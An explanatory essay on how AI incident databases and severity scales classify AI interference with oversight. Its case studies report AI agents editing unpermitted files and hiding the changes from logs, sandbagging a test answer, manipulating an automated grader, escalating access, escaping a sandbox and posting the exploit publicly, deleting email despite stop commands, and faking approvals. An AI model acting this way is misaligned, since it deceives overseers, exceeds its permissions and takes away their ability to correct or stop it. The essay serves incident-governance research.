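# How AI incident databases and severity scales classify interference with oversight

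## Incident records and interference with oversight

AI incident records collect reports of events in which AI systems did harm, nearly did harm, or behaved in ways that worried the people responsible for them. Nonprofit databases, intergovernmental bodies, regulators, independent evaluators and AI developers all keep them, and researchers and lawmakers use them to judge which risks are growing. Most of these records are designed around damage, such as a car hitting someone or a hiring tool discriminating. They are poorly suited to events in which an AI system deceives the people who supervise it, or gets around a restriction they placed on it, without hurting anyone or breaking anything.

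Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one such event in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. During internal testing, an earlier version of the model found a way to edit files that it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. Anthropic discovered this and reports no damage from it. It lists the event among a few cases of the model covering its tracks, which made up fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. The final version of the model produced no clear case of the same behaviour.

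Anyone who keeps a record of AI incidents has to decide whether to include those hidden edits, what type of event to call them, and how serious to rate them.

Whether a database admits a case depends on how it defines an incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on that definition as of July 2025. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors to consider whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there is harm or a credible chain that nearly produced it, and whether the evidence is adequate. The hidden edits meet the first three criteria, but the fourth is harder because an editor would have to name someone or something that was harmed or nearly harmed. An editor could argue for admitting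 the case because the guide lists "unauthorized action" among the things to look for in chatbot and agent cases, but the guide also sets a presumption against admitting model errors that stay inside testing.

Incidents are also classified by type. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides existing taxonomies into those that classify why an event happened and those that classify the harm it did. The hidden edits are easier to classify by cause than by harm. Sidhu and colleagues see no great problem in using several taxonomies at once, because they answer different questions. They are more concerned about conflicting definitions, because a legal definition determines who must report what. Some events fit no existing type. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident involving its agents and a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI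 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that the incident was neither a security breach nor serious harm, the two categories with reporting deadlines in the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed.

Reviewers assign the severity grade last, and they find it hard to agree on one even when harm has occurred. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers read the same ten incident reports and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten incidents is a small sample, but if reviewers grade actual harm this inconsistently, there is little reason to expect consistent grades for events that caused no harm.

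### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit archive that opened in November 2020 and had passed 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Members of the public submit news articles and other documents, and human editors decide whether these describe an incident. The editors record public allegations without trying to adjudicate every fact. Incidents can enter the database without being classified. When it held just over 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted 214 with labels from its main taxonomy of harms and 188 with labels from its main taxonomy of causes.

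The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor that relies entirely on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. Language models classify each cluster as an incident (harm happened), a hazard (harm could plausibly follow) or unrelated, and another model adds the type of harm and its severity. All of these decisions are automated and made within days of the event. Classification is easier when the event caused damage. For the July 2026 entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, the monitor's explanation of its label is based on direct harm to users and their businesses. If an agent hid its edits but destroyed nothing,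 the monitor would have much less evidence to use, and it would have none if the news didn't cover the event.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of these incidents at about 1,600. The tracker collects no events of its own, so it does not grade events that the AIID's editors reject.

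Regulators work from reports that companies must file by law. The European Union's AI Act requires these reports when serious harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also requires companies to report one kind of deception by a model against its developer, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, even if no injury results.

METR, a nonprofit that independently evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 events in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) acted clearly against their users' intentions. An event can be included even if it caused no damage. Thirteen of the 44 come from the Mythos Preview system card.

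All of these bodies depend to some degree on what developers choose to disclose. The hidden edits happened inside Anthropic, where no journalist or customer could have seen them. In September 2026, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Later that month it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports. In October, the company graded two newly disclosed incidents "critical", though it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* in Fortune (Forlini, 2026). METR accepts that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught. Users' public reports fill some of the gap, but unevenly. The observatory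 run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, relies on people posting about incidents on X (Eastern Eye, 2026).

### What interference with oversight is

Oversight means the ways people observe, limit, correct or stop an AI system. Much of it is routine, such as access permissions, activity logs, tests and stop buttons. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a working monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. A flag from that monitor means only that someone should review what the agent did. It does not establish that the agent acted against instructions, so the number of flags is a poor measure of misconduct.

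Interference with oversight is conduct by an AI system that deceives its overseers or weakens their ability to observe, limit, correct or stop it. The definition does not require injury or loss. Cases differ considerably depending on what the conduct acts on.

Some interference affects what overseers can see, such as keeping edits out of a change history or giving a false account of work done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 transcripts of real coding work for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. This is compatible with METR's finding that no agent among its 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, because an agent can weaken one review step in a user's project and still leave a complete log.

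AI agents may also try to get around limits that people set, such as permissions, network restrictions, or a sandbox (a closed environment that confines a program). For example, an agent without a login for a messaging service may search for one it wasn't given. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos Preview responses it monitored in internal use. During training, where tasks often put obstacles in the model's way, Anthropic's review tool flagged the model for escalating its own access in about 0.2% of episodes.

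Tests are a third target of interference. An earlier version of Mythos Preview came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method the instructions prohibited. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. In fewer than ten other instances, a model tried to manipulate an automated judge that kept rejecting its code. This kind of interference can do harm after the test is over, because developers rely partly on test results to decide what to release. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, but this is interference only if the model behaves differently as a result.

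Last, an AI system can interfere with people's ability to correct or stop it. The simplest example is an agent that keeps working after being told to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists circumventing a shutdown mechanism to finish a task as a warning sign. METR reserves the top tier of its severity scale for resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown effort. In a catalogue that began with an assessment in February and March 2026, METR judged that withstanding a determined effort of this kind was well beyond the abilities it had observed in agents.

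A single event can fit more than one of these categories. The agent in the opening case broke a limit and then hid the breach, so a record that allows only one label would omit either the breach or the concealment.

### Four boundary cases

If a coding agent misreads a test result and tells its user that the program works, it has made an honest error rather than deceived the user, because it had no information to the contrary and concealed nothing. However, a lie would have been worded the same way. In the cover-up cases, Anthropic had evidence beyond the model's output because its researchers examined the model's internal activity and found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation alongside the relevant reasoning. People outside the developer can rarely do this, and those who work from transcripts have to group behaviors that look alike. For example, *Measuring coding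 agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions, but this category includes overconfident claims as well as hidden errors, so the figure should not be read as a rate of lying.

Errors that weaken a means of oversight need different treatment, because that half of the definition depends on effect. A researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests concealment. But if staff were relying on those runs to check a model, the event counts as interference caused by carelessness, because they lost that check.

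When an agent has been given bad instructions, classifying the incident depends on how much of its conduct somebody asked for. In another of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had requested. Only the posting is interference, because the people who set the limit had approved the escape. The same distinction applies to a less tidy episode at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-safety filters, and had misconfigured some prompts. In some runs the agents still went beyond their instructions when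 they could have completed the task as intended. Following an instruction is less of an excuse when the person giving it has no authority over the safeguard. If a user tells an agent to disable its developer's monitoring and the agent complies, the developer's oversight is weaker even though the user had the idea, and a record should list the cause as misuse.

The sandbox escape was also elicited behaviour, meaning that it appeared in a test designed to provoke it. METR's catalogue and SB 53's clause on deception both exclude such tests, but neither excludes testing in general. For example, 18 of METR's 44 incidents come from its own capability evaluations, in which agents cheated even though the tests weren't designed to make them cheat. The AIID's presumption against errors that stay inside testing is broader and would apply to both kinds of test.

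Elicited behaviour calls for some caution, because misbehaviour under heavy prompting shows that a system can misbehave but is much weaker evidence that it tends to. The evidence is still worth keeping. Anthropic found that the technique a model used in a requested escape matched one it had used unasked during training, when it got past network restrictions and downloaded data to shortcut its task in about 0.01% of episodes. Elicited interference is best treated as interference under a separate heading. The Institute for Security and Technology does something similar with its warning levels. The first level covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and isolated incidents in real use raise the level to the second.

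Whether deception counts as interference with oversight depends on who was deceived. A user who directs an agent and checks its work is one of its overseers, so lying to that user about the work is interference. A stranger who receives a misleading message from the agent may be harmed but does not oversee it. SB 53's clause is narrower, since it covers only deception aimed at the developer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts lying to users as deception in its own right. METR's catalogue shows why deception of users and deception of developers need separate entries. In five of its 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, yet METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The user's oversight had failed in those five, while the developer's remained available. When the user is also an employee of the developer,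 as in many of Anthropic's examples, the same lie deceives both, and only the state of the logs shows how far the deception reached.

### Misalignment and covertness

The agent in the opening case did something its developer had forbidden, and it hid what it had done. Either can occur without the other. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI transcripts that users shared online, defines misalignment as a difference between a system's goals and the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers, and covertness as the concealment of activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. It uses "scheming" only for the combination of the two.

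Misalignment without covertness is fairly common. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* retells a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some code, which involved deleting files, but forgot to supply the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead and did not try to hide this. Anthropic likewise writes that the bypass attempts its monitoring detected "never attempted to be subtle", though a monitor is most likely to miss subtle attempts.

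Covertness without misalignment is harder to picture. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the example of unfaithful reasoning, where the reasoning a model writes down differs from the reasoning that produced its answer. The answer may be correct and what the user wanted, but overseers who use the written reasoning as a check still lose some of their ability to see how the model reached it. Their table also lists situational awareness under covertness, which seems a stretch because a system can recognise its circumstances without hiding anything.

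Whether the hidden edits count as scheming depends on how "misaligned goals" is defined. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to finish the task its user had set, and had no unrelated hidden goal. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count even a single action against user intentions or company policy as misalignment, so their definition would include this case. Someone who thinks scheming requires a secret long-term aim would exclude it. The case counts as interference with oversight under either definition, because the edits were missing from the log regardless of the model's goal.

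Separating how often a model behaves deceptively from how well it evades detection matters most when a record is meant to show change over time, since one can fall while the other rises. The Mythos Preview card reports that behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. It also reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. A count of detected scheming could therefore fall because a model schemes less, which would be an improvement, or because it evades monitors better.

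## Which events count as incidents, near misses or hazards

A detected case of interference adds to a public count only if it meets a database's definition of an incident. Three collections that work from public reports have published definitions based on harm: the AIID, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. Atherton and McGregor give the AIID's definitions in their guide for editors. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote the OECD's in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, and Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's.

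| Term | Definition | Interference that does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated" | Enters only if an editor can name what it harmed or nearly harmed |
| AIID issue | Harm or near harm, again alleged, "that has yet to occur or be detected" | Can enter, but without an incident number |
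| OECD incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" (a) injury or harm to health, (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment | Stays out, because "leads to" requires actual harm |
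| OECD serious incident | The same, where the harm is death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm under (d) | Stays out |
| OECD disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | Stays out |
| OECD hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident | Enters if someone judges later harm plausible |
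| OECD serious hazard | The same, where the plausible outcome is a serious incident or a disaster | Enters if someone judges grave later harm plausible |
| AIAAIC incident | A sudden event, known to the public, that takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and does harm or "potentially" could | Mostly stays out, because a quiet act rarely takes any of those forms |

The word "alleged" in the AIID's definition lowers the standard of proof, since editors need only a credible public claim, but there must still be an alleged harm. The word "potentially" in AIAAIC's definition would admit an event that harmed nobody, but its list of the forms an incident can take excludes most concealed acts, such as the hidden edits to Anthropic's files, which interrupted nothing and caused no emergency. AIAAIC also requires an incident to be public, so an event that a developer keeps secret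 doesn't count.

The schemes also classify near misses differently. The AIID counts them as incidents, as does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, while Perset and Aranda count them as hazards. The AIID's total of "incidents" therefore includes events that the OECD would exclude from its own. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues said that the AIID would harmonise its issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue" for its own category. Matching the two categories would be awkward anyway, because an OECD hazard can be either an AIID issue or an AIID near harm.

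### Near harm

Atherton and McGregor define a near harm as a chain of events that could readily have produced harm if an outside factor had not prevented it. That factor has to be independent of the AI system, so a built-in safeguard working as designed doesn't qualify. An event is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where the harm that almost happened is obvious.

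It is much harder to say what the hidden edits almost caused. They may have introduced a fault, or they may have been harmless. The gap in the change history would have mattered only if someone later needed that history to trace a problem. Harm was possible, but it depended on several further events, so it would not "readily" have followed from the edits.

The requirement for an outside factor is also hard to apply to interference, which usually comes to light when some part of oversight works. If an automated monitor halts an agent, a built-in safeguard has contained the event, so the AIID would usually not call it a near harm. An engineer who happens to find the edits seems closer to an outside factor, like the worker who cut the power. However, the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows, so an employee whose job is to review the agent's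 work is arguably part of the system too. The classification could then depend on who noticed the conduct, which has little to do with how worrying it was. The rule makes sense for the robot, since a machine that stops itself has behaved safely, but it makes less sense for an agent that tried to evade a monitor and failed, because the agent and the safeguard were working against each other.

The guide offers two ways around these problems. Its section on security treats a weakness as an incident once a system's unsafe authority produces "actual unauthorized access, disclosure, manipulation, or control". The hidden edits were unauthorised changes to files, so an editor could argue that this rule covers them. The concealment could qualify separately because it left entries missing from the change history, and the guide's list of harmed interests includes "information integrity", which covers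 the completeness of a record system. However, Atherton and McGregor ask for an adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself, and their presumption about testing still applies, so two careful editors could reach opposite decisions about the case.

The presumption about testing does not hold when a test affects the outside world. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the Mythos Preview sandbox escape as Incident 1613, although it happened during an evaluation and its title mentions no injury or loss. The title describes the model posting exploit details to public websites, the part of the episode that reached the outside world. The roundup also includes Incident 1604, in which OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, reportedly compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of the titles in the roundup refers to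 the hidden edits, which stayed inside Anthropic.

An editor who rejects a case as an incident can still file it as an issue. The words "or be detected" in the definition of an issue fit a concealed act fairly well, since it may have done damage that nobody has found. But the category exists mainly for vulnerabilities and general concerns. One example on the AI Incident Database site is an article about altered street signs fooling machine-learning systems, which is not an incident because nobody has yet exploited the weakness. The hidden edits differ because an agent actually made them. Filing them as an issue would also lose information, since the incident number links a summary, a date and the parties involved.

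### Plausible harm

Classifying an event as a hazard under the OECD's definition requires predicting whether it could plausibly lead to harm, not showing that harm almost happened. Perset and Aranda set no minimum probability and no time limit for this prediction. They explain that risk depends on both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, but because the definition says only "plausibly", the person classifying the event has to decide how much of either is enough.

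The forecast for the hidden edits depends on whether one judges the act or the tendency behind it. One set of edits in one software project could plausibly lead to a bug. A model that breaks rules and hides it could plausibly disrupt critical infrastructure if someone put it in charge of part of a power grid, which might make it a serious hazard. The definition permits either reading, because it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and Perset and Aranda say that hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life. An obvious objection to the more alarming reading is that the edits came from a version Anthropic has since replaced, which may never run a power grid or any other system.

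Interference can therefore enter the OECD's scheme more easily than the AIID's, but the label is less informative, because "hazard" covers both an agent that deceives its overseers and a car with an unreliable sensor. The scheme also defines property broadly. Perset and Aranda count reputational harm to an organisation as harm to property, so a developer that suffers bad press over an agent's conduct has arguably been harmed. Oddly, the publicity could then turn a hazard into an incident without any further action by the agent.

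The OECD used its categories in a standard form for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 of 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks, one of which is a portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the frameworks, and the other 19 fill gaps. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

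Someone reporting the hidden edits on this form could easily choose "hazard" for severity, but the type of harm is harder to choose. The options are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human rights, and "other", so the reporter has to predict a harm or choose "other". An optional field records how much autonomy people gave the system, for example whether a human was "in the loop", but no field records whether the system got around that arrangement or which means of oversight it acted on. A reporter could explain all this in the description, but analysts can't easily count free text. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has the same gap in its list of harms, though reporters using it do describe what the system did before they describe the impact.

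### An agent that kept deleting email

Incident 1542 in the AIID involves an agent that ignored orders to stop, and the records differ on whether it did any damage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to manage her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

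The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the OpenClaw agent "attempted to delete" emails despite repeated commands to stop. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds. The OECD monitor classes the event as an incident because it harmed property and disrupted normal operations.

This disagreement doesn't affect whether the event qualifies for the AIID. If the emails were lost, there was harm. If Yue reached the computer in time, there was a near harm, which she prevented like the worker who cuts the power. The AIID lists harmed and nearly harmed parties in a single field, so that list doesn't show which occurred. Under the OECD's definitions, the event is an incident if the agent deleted the emails and a hazard if Yue stopped it first, even though the agent's disobedience would be the same in both cases.

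Both records prominently mention the ignored commands, but the event qualifies because of the harm it caused. If the agent had only kept sorting mail into folders after Yue told it to stop, she would have had just as little control over it. However, an AIID editor would have struggled to identify a harm, and including the event in the OECD's monitor would have required a forecast of harm.

The AIID entry also treats two failures as one, though they matter differently for controllability. Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier parts of a long session to save space. That would explain why it acted without her approval, but it doesn't obviously explain why it continued despite repeated commands to stop, which presumably came later. Storing standing instructions separately is one way to guard against the first failure. The second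 concerns whether a user can halt an agent that is already working, and the entry gives no cause for it.

### A rise in reports of lost control

The OECD's monitor recorded a story of 29 August 2026 about AI loss of control as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, and labelled it an incident. The story covered more than 300 cases that the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had logged in July, almost twice June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

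The AI-generated explanation cites "multiple realized harms", including injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure. These two resemble items in the OECD's definition but don't quite match them. A cyberattack on someone doesn't ordinarily injure them, although Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and the entry carries a "psychological" tag. The definition also refers to critical infrastructure, which is narrower than digital infrastructure. The explanation lists "coordinated unauthorized actions" as another realised harm, but this describes conduct and matches none of the definition's four harms, so the model seems to have counted interference as an incident by labelling it a harm.

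The incident label also covers cases that would not count as incidents on their own. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) describes an agent in the observatory's data that faked confirmation of an approval. If that agent did no damage, its conduct was at most a hazard, but this entry treats it as part of an incident. Илюхин (2026), in *Число случаев саботажа ИИ в мире удвоилось*, relays a remark from The Guardian, which first reported the story, that most of the cases caused no catastrophic damage. This doesn't prove the label wrong, since an OECD incident need not be a catastrophe, but it suggests that a minority of harmful cases may have determined the label for all of them. The explanation also cites the "scale and nature" of the cases, although the definition sets no threshold for scale.

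An AIID editor would probably handle the story differently. Atherton and McGregor treat an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events, and their advice on service outages warns against using scale as a substitute for harm. An editor could still record an individual post about an agent as an incident if it documented a harm well enough. The same 300 cases could therefore appear as one incident in the OECD's monitor and as an issue plus a few incidents in the AIID. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure should count once or many times as an open problem.

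The OECD's monitor also covers events outside real use. In September 2026 its list of about 17,000 incidents and hazards included a story about AI agents that developed opaque communication and undermined human oversight in simulated environments. The AIID's presumption against failures that stay inside testing would apply to that story.

### How collection shapes the record

To be counted, an event also has to reach the people or programs that apply the definition. At the OECD, this depends on how journalists write about it. A small language model discards stories that look unrelated, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of an event's three articles read like accounts of a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the third contains better evidence of harm. The OECD reports that about 1,000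 AI-related events enter this process each day, and it gives two figures for how many come out, roughly 10 and roughly 30.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This works reasonably well for a car crash, but concealment often takes longer to establish, because someone has to compare what the agent reported with what it did. OpenAI took months to discover the two incidents it graded critical. An entry written in the first days of such a case would probably describe an ordinary malfunction, and the evidence of deception might never be added to it.

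The AIID has no such time limit, but its editors can be slow to add incidents. Incident 1542 happened on 23 February 2026 and received its number on 18 June, almost four months later. It was one of a batch of 148 incidents added between May and July, some of which date from 2020. An earlier roundup on the AIID's site includes Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024. A chart of new entries by month would therefore mostly show when editors added incidents rather than when the incidents happened.

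Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search local coverage and work backwards, and about 15 of the 148 incidents concern that country. The entire group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse has 11 incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. For the same reason, the increase from 108 new incidents in the three months to January 2026 is weak evidence that AI systems were doing more harm.

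The 11 cases are also mixed, so their number is a poor indicator of interference. Judging by their titles, six involve people exploiting or misusing AI, such as a ransomware operation and an attempt to manipulate a court's AI system with a hidden prompt. Two concern bad advice or analysis. In the other three, an AI system seems to have gone beyond what people allowed: Yue's email agent, the Hugging Face compromise and the Mythos Preview posts. Atherton held over several agentic cases from late July for the following roundup, so the group will probably grow.

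The observatory's figures include conduct that caused no damage, which makes them more relevant to interference than either database. But they also rise when more people use agents or become more willing to complain about them in public, as InternetUA's account acknowledges. Without an estimate of how much people were using agents in June and July, the near-doubling can't show that the agents became less obedient.

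### Narrow and broad definitions

Legal certainty is a good reason to keep the definition of an incident narrow, because a company with a duty to report needs to be able to tell whether it has complied. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider scope also creates more work for those who report and for the authorities who receive the reports, especially if people have to read each one. The other main argument is that a narrow definition makes reports easier to compare across countries, which are more likely to agree on whether someone died than on whether an agent meant to deceive. Perset and colleagues want countries to adopt common criteria early because aligning different systems afterwards would be expensive, and they favour fixed answers over free text where possible.

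Harm is sometimes harder to establish than this suggests. In the email case, two public records differ on whether the agent deleted anything. The narrow approach works best for deaths and large losses, which leave plenty of evidence, and gives less certainty about minor damage.

The main argument for a broad definition is that it gives early warning. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also report the argument that recording every incident can reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but become severe in aggregate. This seems especially relevant to interference, since a steady rise in bypassed permissions could be important even though any single one may not be. A broad definition also makes more use of what people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud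 services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

Adding near misses would not be enough to capture interference, because a near miss still requires a harm that almost happened. Paeth and colleagues mention a much wider alternative from other researchers, "algorithmic troubles", which are events in which an algorithmic system causes anxiety or concern about how it functions. The hidden edits would qualify, but so would many rumours, and the count would rise and fall with public anxiety about AI.

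It would be more practical to keep the narrow definition for legal duties and record other events in a second category, as the AIID and the OECD already do to some extent. Their second categories are poorly suited to recording evidence about interference, because an AIID issue has no incident number to tie its facts together and an OECD hazard depends on a guess about future harm. A second category would be more useful if it recorded what the agent did and which safeguard it affected, without requiring anyone to predict the damage.

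## Kinds of harm and severity measured by damage

After an event enters a database, someone has to record the kind of harm it caused and how severe it was. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a framework of harms in 2023 and had its staff label AIID incidents by hand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later built an automated severity scale on CSET's categories. Both sets of labels include fields that seem relevant to interference with oversight, such as how autonomous the system was and whether its goals conflicted with human ones. But the severity grades measure damage, so a deception that caused no damage gets the lowest grade.

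### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) lists four elements that must be present for an event to count as AI harm under CSET's framework: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. An entity can be a person, a company, a place or a thing. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. For example, a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not AI harm.

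Three of these elements are easy to find in the hidden edits. Anthropic is an entity, Mythos Preview is an AI system, and the model made the edits. The remaining question is whether Anthropic experienced a harm event, where harm definitely occurred, or a harm issue, where harm had a reasonable probability of occurring.

Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. It includes injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The threshold is low, since scraped skin counts as an injury in CSET's version of the framework for the AIID. Intangible harm cannot be directly observed or has no material effect. The suggested categories are detrimental content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of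 privacy. Hoffmann and Frase also mention psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation, and loss of trust or belief.

Tangible harm is classified separately from intangible harm because people agree about it more readily. In one AIID incident, a Scottish football club used an automated camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

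Of the listed harms, loss of trust comes closest to interference, because a developer that catches its model hiding edits has good reason to trust it less. But developers lose trust only when they discover the deception, so if the model had hidden its edits from Anthropic perfectly, there would have been no harm of this type to record.

AIID annotators had no field for loss of trust. CSET's version for the database covers only three "special interest" intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights, liberties or democratic norms. None of these fits the hidden edits. Hoffmann and Frase chose these three because they were fairly common in the database, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess. They left out privacy violations and psychological harm, though they considered both relevant to AI.

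The AIID version also grades how close a tangible harm came to happening. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that runs a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the potential for harm was imminent, which they call a near miss. If the junction is empty, there was still a non-imminent potential for harm, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone another day. The hidden edits are most like the empty junction, since nothing suggests that they almost cost anyone money.

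For intangible harm, CSET dropped the distinction between what happened and what might have happened, because the line was hard to draw and the reports often lacked detail. This makes interference harder to classify, because any harm that concealing a change does in itself is intangible, and the labels are least precise for that kind of harm.

The framework could accommodate interference, because Hoffmann and Frase invite users to add categories. They suggest that a vehicle maintenance depot might treat lost time as a tangible harm. A database could similarly add "weakened oversight" as an intangible harm. CSET is unlikely to do this for the AIID, though. It says its annotators labelled nearly 300 incidents from June 2022 to June 2024 and then stopped, well before the agent incidents of 2026.

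### Tests and levels of autonomy

CSET's annotators answered eight questions about an incident's setting before judging whether harm could be expected there. Four of the questions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* distinguish tests by developers, producers or researchers from tests by users, and tests in controlled conditions from tests in operational ones. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* explains that a developer's test in a controlled environment, such as an isolated computer system or a vehicle testing range, is less likely to expose people, property or institutions to harm.

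This works well for a car on a test track, where a crash hurts nobody outside. It works less well for interference, because a developer's test may be the only setting where anyone can catch it, and the same model may later run elsewhere. The four questions would still help readers of a record of the hidden edits tell internal testing from customer use. But they don't distinguish ordinary tests from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so behaviour that testers provoked would get the same answers as behaviour that nobody was looking for.

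Annotators also recorded an autonomy level, with the most autonomous systems at level 1:

| Level | Arrangement between people and the system |
|---|---|
| Autonomy1 | The system operates without simultaneous human oversight |
| Autonomy2 | The system acts independently, but a human can observe it and override it in real time |
| Autonomy3 | The system provides information, and a human decides whether to act on it |

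These levels describe how people arranged their oversight, not whether it worked. Summer Yue had told her email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which is Autonomy3. The agent then acted on its own while she watched, which looks like Autonomy2, except that her commands to stop had no effect. CSET's field refers to the time of the incident, so a careful annotator might choose Autonomy1. But a spam filter that nobody meant to supervise would also be Autonomy1. A single value can't show that the agent moved from one level to another against its user's instructions. To show that, a record would need both the control people had arranged and the control they actually had.

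The field is even less helpful for concealment, because an annotator would have chosen the same level for the hidden edits if the model had made them openly.

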